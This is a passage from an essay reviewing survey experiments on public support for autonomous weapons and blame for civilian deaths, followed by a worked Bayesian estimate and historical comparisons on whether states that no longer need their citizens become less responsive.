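Autonomous weapons are the closest link between drones and the wider argument about AI, because they reduce a state's need for soldiers who obey orders as well as the risk to soldiers' lives. Experiments that compare them with remotely piloted drones keep the attacker's own people safe in both cases and vary only whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

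In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group in Nigeria. A commander had to choose between two drones to attack a suspected training camp in a village. A human pilot would pick the target for one, and a computer program would pick it for the other. They varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

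When the story gave no information about errors, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the two drones were equally likely to make a mistake doubled the odds of choosing it. When the autonomous drone was somewhat less likely to make a mistake, the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7 percent, these ratios imply that about 13 percent would choose the autonomous drone at equal risk and about 61 percent when it was somewhat safer. Making it much safer added only a few more points, and that increase was not statistically significant.

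Most people seem to assume, before they read any figures, that software makes more mistakes than pilots do. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed on average that an autonomous drone had a 55 percent risk of hitting the wrong target and a piloted one 37 percent. Expected errors don't fully explain the preference for a pilot, because people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer one. One participant wanted "a human that can make the moral choice not to fire".

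That participant saw that an autonomous weapon removes the pilot's conscience as a check on the government, but few others seem to have thought of this. The participants were judging an attack on foreign insurgents. Someone who imagined the same weapon above a protest in her own city might value the pilot's conscience much more.

*Mind over Metal*, a similar experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, found the same sensitivity to errors in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, but this made no significant difference, according to a summary titled *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

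Some people oppose autonomous weapons for reasons other than errors. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found in two American surveys that many people hold a moral conviction about these weapons, while others mainly care about results, especially the protection of civilians. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to judge strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Expected civilian deaths mattered most, but people often preferred a strike with a weapon they found acceptable to a less deadly one with a weapon they disliked. They liked cyberattacks most and nuclear weapons least. The study did not include autonomous weapons, but it suggests that people can reject a weapon with a bad reputation even when its accuracy figures are good.

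A large survey suggests that autonomous weapons are less unpopular than campaigners might hope. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last of these was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. People who thought AI would benefit society were the most supportive of military AI overall. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive, perhaps because they thought it would be dangerous for their country to go without it.

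This seems inconsistent with the 7 percent in the Boko Haram experiment. The most likely explanation is that the experiment offered a human pilot as the alternative, while the survey asked about each use separately. The survey question also described a "defense system" and did not mention civilians. A government that wants autonomous weapons will probably present them more as the survey did, and will seldom ask the public to choose between software and a pilot.

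### Who gets the blame

Software could weaken accountability even if people approve of its use, since voters punish a government only for things they blame it for. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone's operator less if the drone had more autonomy. The level of autonomy made little difference to whether people thought the drone was reliable.

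Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, also looked at the commander. They told 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is an experienced officer in one version and an AI system able to make its own decisions in the other.

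People judged the act equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average responsibility they assigned to pilot and general together hardly changed, but in the AI version part of it went to a machine that no court can punish. The general who sent the AI was still blamed less than the human pilot was for the same crime.

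The shift of blame towards the general could help voters, who can't dismiss a pilot but can remove the government that appointed his commander. But they need to hear about the crime and know who gave the orders. The government can also influence whom they blame by how it describes the weapon. Work by the psychologist Rael Dawtry, summarised in *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), found that people blamed simple factory machines more when the researchers called them "autonomous robots". A defence ministry might escape some of the blame by emphasising how clever its weapons were.

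Worries about accountability may not reduce people's support for autonomous drones. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 57 percent of a separate sample thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but those people were no less likely to support using one. In the main experiment, telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful killings made no significant difference to their support.

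Soldiers may be a stronger check on the use of AI weapons than the public is. In an experiment published by the Modern War Institute, American service members' willingness to work with AI weapons depended partly on how the weapons were overseen. Their willingness matters as long as armed forces need them to run the weapons.

Together, these experiments suggest that the public would not do much to preserve a soldier's ability to refuse. A government that could show its software made fewer mistakes would probably win over most of the people who objected. But the experiments all concern wars, mostly against foreign enemies, so they cannot show whether people would let software replace their own police. A similar experiment Lushenko ran in the United States and Israel should show whether people answer differently when their own country is at war.

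### How much should the drone record change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone starts out 40 percent confident that if AI ended most of a state's need for its people, the state would become much less responsive to them within about 30 years. How much the drone record should change her confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

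A 40 percent chance means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. If the record is 1.5 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 1, a 50 percent chance. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would give 42 percent, and a ratio of 3 would give 67 percent. The result also depends on her starting probability.

| Starting confidence | Ratio of 1.1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
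| 10% | 11% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | 42% | 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 72% | 78% | 88% |

The ratio is a judgment, but breaking it into parts makes it easier to argue about. One way to get 1.5 is to assign a ratio to each of four findings and multiply them.

| Finding | Assumed ratio |
|---|---|
| Leaders order small operations more readily when their own side is safe | 1.6 |
| American lawyers used the attackers' safety to avoid the 60-day limit | 1.3 |
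| Removing the danger to soldiers raised public support little or not at all | 0.9 |
| Small states with combat drones had no more conflicts than other small states | 0.8 |
| All four multiplied | 1.5 |

Ratios above 1 favour the claim and ratios below 1 count against it. Multiplying them is valid only if each finding adds something new given the others, but the first two come largely from the same few American presidents. If the second adds nothing, the product falls to about 1.15 and her confidence rises only to 43 percent.

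A ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 seems reasonable, and the lower end is easier to defend. If the illustration with four ways of resisting is roughly right, the drone record would look much the same whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 3 would need much better evidence, such as a comparison showing that countries that got drones went on to use force far more often than similar countries without them. Even that would cover only one kind of dependence.

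The chance that AI leads to an unresponsive state also depends on whether AI ends the state's need for its people. If a reader thinks that has a 30 percent chance of happening, then raising her estimate that such a state would become unresponsive from 40 to 50 percent raises the overall chance from 12 to 15 percent. Better evidence on whether AI can replace taxpayers and officials would probably change the overall chance more than further research on drones would.

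### Better comparisons for obedience, money and work

For obedience, the closest comparison is with rulers who recruit their security forces from outside the population. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia, but the monarchy had long brought foreign Sunnis into its police. When mass protests began in 2011, the police cleared the main protest camp, troops arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the king stayed in power. In Egypt, where the army consisted largely of conscripts from the same population as the protesters, the generals declined to save President Hosni Mubarak. A study of many such cases could estimate what happens when a ruler no longer needs obedience from his own people, but it would have to account for foreign support, which Bahrain's king had in abundance.

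Oil states are already a better test than drones of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes, particularly the countries that became more democratic after their oil production peaked. Foreign aid would be a useful second check, because it also lets a government spend without taxing its people, and many countries that receive it have no oil. But donors often attach conditions to aid, and AI profits would come with none.

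The effect of not needing citizens' work is the hardest to study, because almost every state has needed it. Qatar comes fairly close to being an exception, since foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work there. Its citizens receive generous benefits but cannot vote out the emir. But Qatar also lives on gas and oil, so it is hard to separate the effect of not needing citizens' work from the effect of not needing their taxes.

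The mechanisation of cotton farming in the American South avoids that problem. People still picked most of the region's cotton by hand around 1950, but machines picked nearly all of it by about 1970. Landowners, who had great influence over the state governments, no longer needed the labour of many Black families and evicted large numbers of them. Yet Black southerners gained effective voting rights in 1965, during this change. Their protests mattered a great deal, but so did a federal government that answered to voters elsewhere and could overrule the southern states. A national government that stopped needing its own people would have no higher government to overrule it.
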